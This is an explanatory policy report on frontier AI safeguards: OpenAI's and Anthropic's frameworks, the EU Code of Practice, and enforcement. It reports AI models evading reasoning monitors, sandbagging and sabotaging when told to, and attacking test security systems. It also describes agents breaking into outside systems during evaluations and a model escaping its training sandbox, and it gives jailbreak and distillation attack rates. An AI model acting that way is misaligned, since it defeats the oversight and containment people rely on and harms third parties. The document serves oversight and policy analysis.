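An attacker can also avoid a model's safeguards by training a second model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The copy may then have similar skills without the protections. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes tests of whether attackers could recover the model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable as training material. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. But OpenAI also warns that a copy trained on many harmless answers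 about coding and cyber defence may learn skills that are useful for attack, so blocking harmful answers cannot fully remove this risk.

### Five claims about a model that acts by itself

A misaligned model, one that pursues something its developer did not intend, could also cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI lists five claims that staff can make about this risk.

| Claim | What staff argue | Example of evidence |
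|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm by itself | It fails tests of long, undirected tasks |
| Value alignment | It avoids harmful actions even without instructions | Red-teamers fail to provoke deception or scheming |
| Instruction alignment | It follows instructions that rule out the harm | It stays within users' instructions in large realistic trials |
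| System oversight | People and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful actions | Monitors catch an agent that red-teamers trained to misbehave |
| System architecture | It lacks the access it would need, such as internet connections or passwords | Red-teamers fail to break the restrictions |

The first of these is an inability claim. OpenAI lists "Not applicable" for it in the appendix of possible safeguards for each claim, because the claim depends on a capability evaluation.

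Including it makes sense because a severe harm may require several capabilities, and the High threshold measures only some of them. Suppose a model can find and exploit software flaws when an expert tells it where to look, but loses track of any project that lasts more than an hour. The model would be dangerous if a criminal group used it, so OpenAI would need safeguards against malicious users. But it could not run a long attack by itself, so OpenAI could consistently treat that inability as sufficient protection against such attacks, even though the model has another dangerous capability.

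The drawback is that "our safeguards are sufficient" can then mean two different things. For one path to harm, OpenAI has a protection that it can test and repair, while for another it has only a test result suggesting that the model lacks a needed ability. That result can be wrong for any of the reasons that undermine other inability claims, such as poor elicitation or a model that deliberately underperforms, and OpenAI cannot patch it. It may also stop being true when someone gives the model better tools, even if the safeguards haven't changed. A reader of a Safeguards Report would have to check each path to learn how much of the safety depends on protections.

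A system architecture claim is also a claim about what the model cannot do, but the limit comes from restrictions that OpenAI has placed on the model, and engineers can strengthen those restrictions.

### Biology: refusals, classifiers and outside tests

OpenAI planned its first full set of biology safeguards in June 2025, a month before it launched ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High in biology. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the layers as training the model to handle requests that could serve good or bad ends, systems to detect and act on misuse, test attacks by expert red-teamers, and security controls. OpenAI said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how much protection was enough.

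A year later, OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the safeguards for the three GPT-5.6 models were its most robust yet. It treated all three models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. But the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the largest of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly.

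The 66% shows that the model seldom obstructed legitimate biologists and let through about a third of the questions SecureBio thought it should stop. A company could defend that balance, but readers would need to know what refusal rate OpenAI had required. The figure does not show that an amateur could have built a weapon, since an attacker would need many useful answers, and SecureBio may define high-risk questions more broadly than OpenAI does.

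The latest models that OpenAI treats as High in biology are GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of Astra with different safeguard layers switched on. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. But when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers on an early version, the model rarely refused, although earlier models had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

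This supports OpenAI's decision to assess each safeguard separately. A test of the complete product would have found nothing wrong, and anyone who later got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the model. But the schedule was tight. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

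### Cybersecurity: the first model without the inability claim

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore largely can't argue that the model is safe because it lacks autonomous capability, since its definition of Critical covers models that can attack well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Within 29 hours, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it had the attack working on the official release.

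OpenAI therefore needed strong evidence about both malicious users and the model's own conduct. Against malicious users, it combined refusal training and classifiers with later detection and disruption of abuse. It also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that looked risky. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so about a fifth as many requests got past Astra.

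The comparison probably overstates the new model's advantage. OpenAI explains in the system card that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training.

A refusal rate is also weak evidence of how well a model resists a persistent attacker. If each attempt were independent, a model that refuses 91.5% of them would refuse ten in a row only about 41% of the time. OpenAI therefore ran a second test, in which automated attackers talk to the model over several turns and adjust to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Both tests left out the production classifiers,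 so they measured only one layer of the defence.

For the second path, OpenAI relied on alignment and monitoring. It tested whether a model facing extremely hard hacking exercises would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

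OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop an action that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the paused action and let it continue. This review is a sensible check on a model acting against the user's wishes, but it would not stop a user who intends harm, which is one reason to assess misuse by users separately from misbehaviour by the model.

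OpenAI prominently reports a weakness in the monitoring. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better, but to the extent that the flags depend on reading its reasoning, it could also mean that Astra reveals less.

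OpenAI admits that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, so OpenAI's safeguards did not improve steadily with the next release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes this admission, thezvi expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors which also see a model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

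In early tests, both GPT-6.2 models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI adjusted the refusal limits and tightened the default restrictions on higher-risk cyber requests. Refusing more requests is a quick way to make up for weaker robustness, but OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions impede some legitimate security research and that the new models are less useful than their predecessor for permitted cyber tasks.

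### What the public can read

The Safeguards Report is an internal document. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards for models beyond the High threshold, but it may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or its intellectual property. It has published its evidence in the system cards for models such as GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, rather than as complete Safeguards Reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on safeguards and threat modelling. Anthropic published its ASL-3 report separately, with redactions.

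The system cards are long and often report failures openly, as the passages on monitoring show. Outside testers supplement them; SecureBio, for example, published a full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra. But the framework requires outside tests of safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants them and good testing is available. Even then, readers can only compare a model's result with those of other models, unless OpenAI also discloses what result it required.

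### How small is "sufficiently minimized"?

OpenAI's framework gives numbers for the size of the harm it aims to prevent but sets no numerical limit on how likely that harm may be. It has no equivalent of the limit *T* in AISI's example safety case. Two Safety Advisory Groups could therefore read the same report, agree that Heron 2 adds £35 million a year in expected damage, and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

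*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the current version of OpenAI's framework, announced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. These requirements are mostly procedural. Staff must set the result that each safeguard has to achieve, but the choice of result is theirs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then considers the model's capability, the threat model, the evidence for the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger protections.

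OpenAI relies on judgement mainly because a score can mislead. It makes this argument about capability decisions, where it wants the group to consider how sound each test is as well as the result. For example, the GPT-6 Astra system card reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but on one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the score. A refusal rate could also be inflated if a model had learned to recognise the test prompts. OpenAI also says that many of the safeguards it lists need further research, and it offers them as examples, not a checklist.

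These are good reasons not to let a single score settle the decision, but weaker reasons for having no stated limit, because the group could use a limit and still judge whether the evidence shows that a model is below it. OpenAI could say, for instance, that a release must not raise the yearly chance of a severe harm by more than one in 10,000, and then explain how confident it is that the release meets this limit. The estimate would be rough, but critics could dispute it, as they could Anthropic's figures on the pace of AI research. They have no such figure to dispute when the standard is "sufficiently minimize".

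The lack of a limit matters more because the advisory group does not make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can reject the group's recommendation, accept the residual risk or decide without consulting the group. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", which suggests that it wants to keep a divided committee from delaying a decision. The board is the remaining check. Its Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse those decisions.

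This leaves the person responsible for the company's commercial success to decide how much risk is acceptable. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. These are allegations about the company's conduct in general. A published limit would help OpenAI answer them, because outsiders could see whether leadership had kept to it.

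### Extending the argument to training

The framework's High-level safeguards apply mainly when OpenAI deploys a model, but OpenAI's most serious known failure in 2026 happened during a test. In July, AI agents running an internal hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, but it was not using them in the evaluation. Anthropic had likewise not applied its strong protections to its contractor platforms.

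The framework rewrite that OpenAI announced in August was also a response to rising capability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's models were nearing or crossing the existing thresholds, and that Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for going beyond the current framework, with monitoring, alignment and security measures at every stage of training. The GPT-6.2 system card, published in November, still used the existing thresholds.

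The August post also gave some of the most specific performance targets OpenAI has published for a safeguard. Its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Astra needed 12 hours or more to build its attacks, so an hour's delay would be tolerable if the monitors detected the early steps, but it would be too long for a model that could finish in minutes.

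By November, OpenAI could act much faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If Control Room fails, frontier research models cannot run until it works again. In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from its training environment, and according to OpenAI a monitor caught it. In the framework's terms, the system architecture claim failed but the oversight claim held. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

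In September 2026, OpenAI also said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to attack their own test environments to find gaps, keep records that an AI agent cannot alter, and track whether models recognise that they are in a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines did not cover deployment.

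In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out layers of protection for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated test environments (sandboxes). The Insider reports that any research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification. When OpenAI's own staff use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, OpenAI protects against misuse as well as misalignment.

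A Safeguards Report becomes necessary when a model crosses a capability threshold, so an inability claim can still make the report unnecessary. The documentation OpenAI wants for training, however, is due before the work continues, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. The developer can include an inability claim in its argument for continuing but must still make that argument.

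OpenAI has also invited outsiders to test parts of these arguments. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. OpenAI describes this work as complementing its own safety cases. Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers:

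- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI's own tests already provide evidence against the fourth claim, because Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to. Apollo will have to judge whether a model would do the same without instructions, and whether its actions would reveal the evasion even if its reasoning did not.

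Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can assess. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

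## How does the EU Code of Practice treat the two claims?

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves whether a model meets their policies. In the EU they must also justify the decision to a regulator. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send a report on each of their most advanced models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which sets out what goes into the report, a company has to show that a model's risk is acceptable. It can use an inability claim, a safeguard claim or both, and the chapter does not separate the two.

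Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories, while xAI signed only this chapter. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which currently means those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the AI Act. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

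### One test for both claims

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. For each risk, Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. The signatory may also use other measures, such as estimates of risk, to define the tiers. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

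Because of that last condition, a company always makes some inability claim. Even if its model has passed two tiers and depends on filters, the company needs grounds for thinking the model has not reached the next tier. Anthropic's Policy 2.2 worked similarly. The condition does not cap capability, though, because a company whose model reaches the top tier can define a higher one.

Reaching a tier does not by itself make the risk unacceptable. METR's template for company frameworks, based on the third draft of the Code, described an "unacceptable" tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". The final Code has no such label and leaves each company to explain how it uses its tiers, but safeguards still count in deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

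Under Measures 1.2 and 4.2, the company identifies and analyses the risks before release and decides whether they are acceptable. It may go ahead only if they are. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withhold the model, then repeat the assessment from the beginning.

Of the two invented models from earlier sections, Heron could pass the first round of this procedure on an inability claim, because it scored 25 against a danger mark of 60. Heron 2 would add £365 million a year in expected damage without safeguards, which is above its developer's limit of £50 million. Refusals and filters would reduce this to £35 million, so Heron 2 could pass in the second round.

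A company that cannot decide whether the risk is acceptable may not release the model, so the burden of proof is on the company, as it was under Anthropic's either-or rule. But a company that cannot tell whether its model has reached a capability tier may still release it if its safeguards would make the risk acceptable either way.

### One safety margin for several kinds of error

The Code of Practice requires a company to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for changes after the assessment, such as new capabilities, and for errors in the assessment, such as poor elicitation. It must also allow for safeguards that someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts. The Code does not specify how wide the margin should be, only that it must be appropriate for the risk.

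These errors are worth considering together because two small ones can add up to a wrong decision. Suppose Heron 2's true chances of helping an attacker succeed are a tenth higher than its developer thinks. The protected model then adds £43 million of damage a year instead of £35 million. Or suppose the capability estimate is right, but attackers need 1.8 days instead of two to get each answer past the safeguards. The added damage is then about £45 million, if the chance of success rises in a straight line between the values given earlier. Either error alone leaves Heron 2 under the £50 million limit, but both together raise the added damage to about £54 million, which means the developer should not have released the model.

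Deactivation is the easiest of these failures to overlook, as Anthropic's eleven months without biology classifiers on its contractor platforms showed.

### Evidence about capability

The EU Code of Practice sets a minimum standard for the elicitation behind an inability claim. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and be able to draw out as much capability as the attackers in the company's risk scenarios could. They must also test the model with the kinds of tools customers are likely to give it, including tools already used with similar models, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

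The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which is the helpful-only version if the company has one. Where appropriate, they should also see the model's written reasoning and internal signals. The company must give them enough time, and engineering help to find software faults and refusals that lower the scores. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. By that guide, SecureBio's schedule for GPT-6.2 Astra was short, although SecureBio did only part of the testing before release.

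Independent outside evaluators must also run tests. A company that searches early and still finds nobody qualified may proceed without these tests, but must then treat their absence as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Who counts as qualified and independent is open to interpretation. The AI Office held a workshop on the question and summarised it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

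After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the counterpart of that version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators may find capabilities that the first tests missed. The company may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

These duties still depend on which scenarios the company chooses. If it considers only scenarios involving amateurs, its testers do not have to match what a state could get the model to do.

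### Evidence about safeguards

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks or attempts to remove refusals by fine-tuning. Which safeguards are sufficient depends partly on how the company releases the model, because refusals offer little protection once anyone can download the weights. Samwald and colleagues list examples such as input and output filters, refusals, access limited to vetted users, and filtering of training data, but require none of them.

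Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it has to test that safeguard. Heron's developer could test its filters lightly, because the model would be acceptable without them. Heron 2 is acceptable only because of its safeguards, so its developer would need something like the long red-teaming exercise described earlier. The tests must cover whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got past them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

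Measure 7.3 then brings the two claims together by requiring the company, in its report to the AI Office, to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For Heron 2, those figures would be £35 million and £365 million, so a reader could see that the safeguards remove about 90% of the risk. A single figure for residual risk would hide this, because £35 million could also be the risk from a weak model with no safeguards.

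But Samwald and colleagues also accept qualitative estimates of risk, so instead of giving numbers, a company could report that its safeguards reduce the risk from "critical" to "moderate". The AI Office would learn that the company relies on its safeguards, but not how much protection would be lost if one of them failed.

The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. For Heron 2, one such condition might be a universal jailbreak that stays public for more than a month. The company has to update its report if such a condition occurs, if there is a serious incident, or if better test methods suggest that its assessment was wrong. For its most capable models, it generally has to send the AI Office an update every six months.

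The public may see little of this, because companies have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive details. CSET argues that this significantly limits public scrutiny.

### Lighter duties for weaker models

Two provisions reduce a company's duties if its model is no more dangerous, or less capable, than one that already exists.

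| Provision | What the company compares its model with | What the company no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Similarly safe or safer" model | A "safe reference model" that the company knows well | Hire outside evaluators before release, give others free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report |
| Security exemption | A more capable model whose weights are public | Follow the chapter's rules on protecting weights and infrastructure |

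Both depend on a comparative inability claim. The company only has to show that its model adds little or nothing to what another model already makes possible, not that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon.

To be a safe reference model, a model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have gone through the full assessment. The company must also know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. A new model is similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

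- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

The minor increases that the Code allows could add up over several generations of models. If each model scores two points higher than the last and becomes the reference for the next, the fifth successor scores ten points higher than the original. A company must leave a wide safety margin in these comparisons, but the chapter does not clearly require it to compare new models with the original. When they measure uplift, OpenAI and Anthropic avoid a similar problem by comparing each model with the tools available in a fixed year.

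The rationale for the security exemption is that a thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free to download. However, the chapter refers to a model's capabilities in general, and a model can be worse than a public one at most tasks but better at biology. An exemption based on average performance would then leave the more dangerous weights less protected. The company would also have to compare the public model with the version of its own model that a thief could make by removing the refusals.

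The AI Office appears wary of companies using such comparisons too freely. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German news article, describes a July 2026 meeting between the office and the signatories. The office said companies could use marginal-risk clauses, which concern the danger a model adds to what is already available, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof.

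### When the reference model depends on safeguards

The chapter does not prevent a company from choosing a reference model that is acceptable only because of its safeguards. Claude Opus 4 could be such a model. Anthropic released it in May 2025, before the chapter came out, so it did not need to go through the full assessment first. Anthropic had been unable to rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections. OpenAI also released o3 before the chapter came out, but on the basis of an inability claim.

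The consequences are easiest to see with three invented successors to Heron 2, which scored 85 without safeguards. The danger mark is still 60.

| New model | Score without safeguards | Safeguards | Is it similarly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron Lite | 70 | None | No, because it lacks the safeguards that made Heron 2 acceptable |
| Heron 3 | 85 | Same as Heron 2 | Yes, if they work equally well on the new model |
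| Heron 4 | 95 | Same as Heron 2 | No, although the public versions might get the same scores |

Heron Lite is less capable than Heron 2 and would easily meet the benchmark condition. But it fails the last condition because its missing safeguards are a known difference that would raise the risk. A company therefore cannot use a safeguard claim about one model to support an inability claim about another.

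For Heron 3, the developer would in effect apply Heron 2's safeguard claim to a new model. The benchmarks cannot show whether that is justified, because they measure capability rather than resistance to jailbreaks. The last condition covers only differences the developer knows about, and the developer may not know that the new model refuses less reliably. SecureBio found this problem in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Heron 3's developer would still have to test the safeguards itself, because the model depends on them, but it would not have to hire an outside evaluator, who might notice problems it had missed.

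The chapter does not state outright which versions of Heron 2 and Heron 4 the developer should compare. Its glossary defines "model" as a single version when a developer compares two models. If the developer compares the public versions, both will refuse most dangerous questions and may get similar scores, which would hide the ten-point difference between the models. The better reading is that the developer must also compare the versions without safeguards, because the last condition covers differences in capability and the benchmarks have to follow the chapter's rules on testing. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing risk.

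A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone finds a lasting way past its safeguards. The company then has six months to find another reference model or take on the full duties for any model that relied on the comparison. This delay applies only to the duties the company had been able to skip. Under Measure 4.2, it still has to keep the risk acceptable, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model much sooner. Waiting six months to do so could be dangerous, since risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues.

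### How OpenAI fills in the tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code and also serves as its framework under California's frontier AI law. It exists alongside the *Preparedness Framework* and covers much smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
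|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help for experts | Meaningful help for novices in making a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Help similar to public resources, or material help with known methods | Lets small organisations carry out attacks on a much larger scale | Attacks well-protected systems without human guidance |
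| Loss of control | Handles complex tasks less well than experts, and deceives only when heavily prompted | Works at about expert level and reliably evades several kinds of monitoring | Outperforms the best experts, and monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion |
| Harmful manipulation | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 uses the same standard as OpenAI's High level. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and its approach to manipulation is at an even earlier stage. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release may deal with manipulation better than testing it beforehand.

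That may be sensible, since an influence campaign depends heavily on how people use a model. But it leaves OpenAI with a safeguard claim and no measure of the capability the safeguards must contain. It is also hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1. Manipulation is one of the four main risks, and the measure lets a company replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside those four. OpenAI must send the AI Office its full framework, which may contain more than the public summary.

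GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has placed at Critical in cybersecurity, appears to fit the description of Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the May framework. If it does, Measure 4.1 would require OpenAI to define a fourth tier and produce evidence that Astra does not reach it.

As in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI considers the risk that remains with safeguards in place but sets no figure for how much is acceptable. Its example of a safety margin is that it has treated models, such as ChatGPT agent, as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This brings OpenAI closer to Anthropic's old default, although it describes a past practice and does not promise to do the same every time. The example covers only uncertainty about capability, and OpenAI gives no comparable example of a margin for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected.

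### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission can now request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request.

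With access to a model, the AI Office could check an inability claim by measuring what a version without safeguards can do, or a safeguard claim by trying to break the safeguards on the public version. For now it prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, meetings where it discusses a company's risk assessments and asks for improvements. It keeps its formal powers for cases where these meetings are not enough. Its staff and budget may also limit what it can test. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

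The first formal cases may concern models in testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The incidents include the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given Claude real internet access. Claude used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The Commission wants to know whether the companies had assessed their models' capabilities properly and how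 they have changed their risk assessments since.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such tests. The Act has exemptions for research before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think it does not apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who interpreted it differently. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

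This dispute matters for inability claims because a good capability test is risky. The Code requires companies to test the model version with the fewest safeguards and to draw out everything it can do. If the model is good at hacking, the main protection during the test is the isolation of the test environment. A company therefore needs a sound argument that the environment will contain the model before it can safely test what the model can do.

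### Companies choose what counts as acceptable

The most common criticism of the chapter is that it leaves each company to decide how much risk to accept. If a rival of Heron 2's developer set its limit at £20 million a year instead of £50 million, it would have to hold back a model that added £35 million. Both companies could comply with the Code if each could justify its limit.

According to CSET, requiring a company to define the criteria beforehand offers some protection, because the company cannot just relax them when it wants to release a model. This protection is limited because the company can still update its framework, as long as it records how and why it did so and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The AI Office would therefore see a change made to allow a release, but the Code does not require the company to get its approval first.

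Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code, contrasts this with aviation in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He wants AI regulators to set explicit limits eventually, but accepts that this is hard while methods for managing AI risk are so new. The aviation limit is useful partly because regulators can compare it with decades of flights and accidents, and no such record exists for AI-assisted weapons attacks.

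In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) examines less visible decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. These decisions affect both claims, because a company that stops early will find less capability during elicitation and fewer jailbreaks during red-teaming. She argues that companies do not have to disclose these choices as decisions, and proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

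The AI Office has grounds to challenge a company's criteria. Measure 4.1 requires a company to justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, so an unexplained limit would not comply. But a justification can follow the Code's structure and still be weak. METR (2025) published a framework template based on the final Code and warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

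The European Commission's guidance has so far been more detailed on who manages risk than on how much risk is acceptable. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for dividing responsibility within a company. Under the Code, a company can meet this duty by assigning an executive who does not run research or product development to monitor how it manages risk. That executive would have less commercial reason to accept a weak inability claim, though the Code does not require the company to give them a veto over releases.

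GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. It also finds that evaluators have concentrated on public products and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes. Users in these programmes often get a model with fewer safeguards, so the AI Office may learn little about that model from a safeguard claim that is well supported for the public version.

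## Which thresholds can safeguards satisfy, and which can they not?

The EU Code of Practice lets a company release a model of any capability, as long as its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. AISI's example safety case takes the same approach and leaves the developer to fill in the limit on added risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have been stricter, at least on paper. Each has named capability levels at which its existing safeguards would not be enough for it to continue.

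### The thresholds side by side

The table separates product safeguards from security controls. Product safeguards are the refusals, filters, user monitoring and access controls around a model in use. Security controls protect the model's weights from theft. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Text | Threshold | What it demands | Can product safeguards meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
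| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High in biology and chemistry | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | Yes, now |
| | High in cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Yes, now, for public release |
| | High in AI self-improvement | Security controls only | No, because the demand concerns theft |
| | Critical in any of the three | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security | Only once a standard exists |
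| Anthropic, policy 2.2 | CBRN-3: significant help for people with basic technical training | ASL-3 safeguards and security | Yes, now |
| | CBRN-4: substantial help for a state weapons programme | ASL-4 safeguards and security, which Anthropic had not specified | Only once a standard exists |
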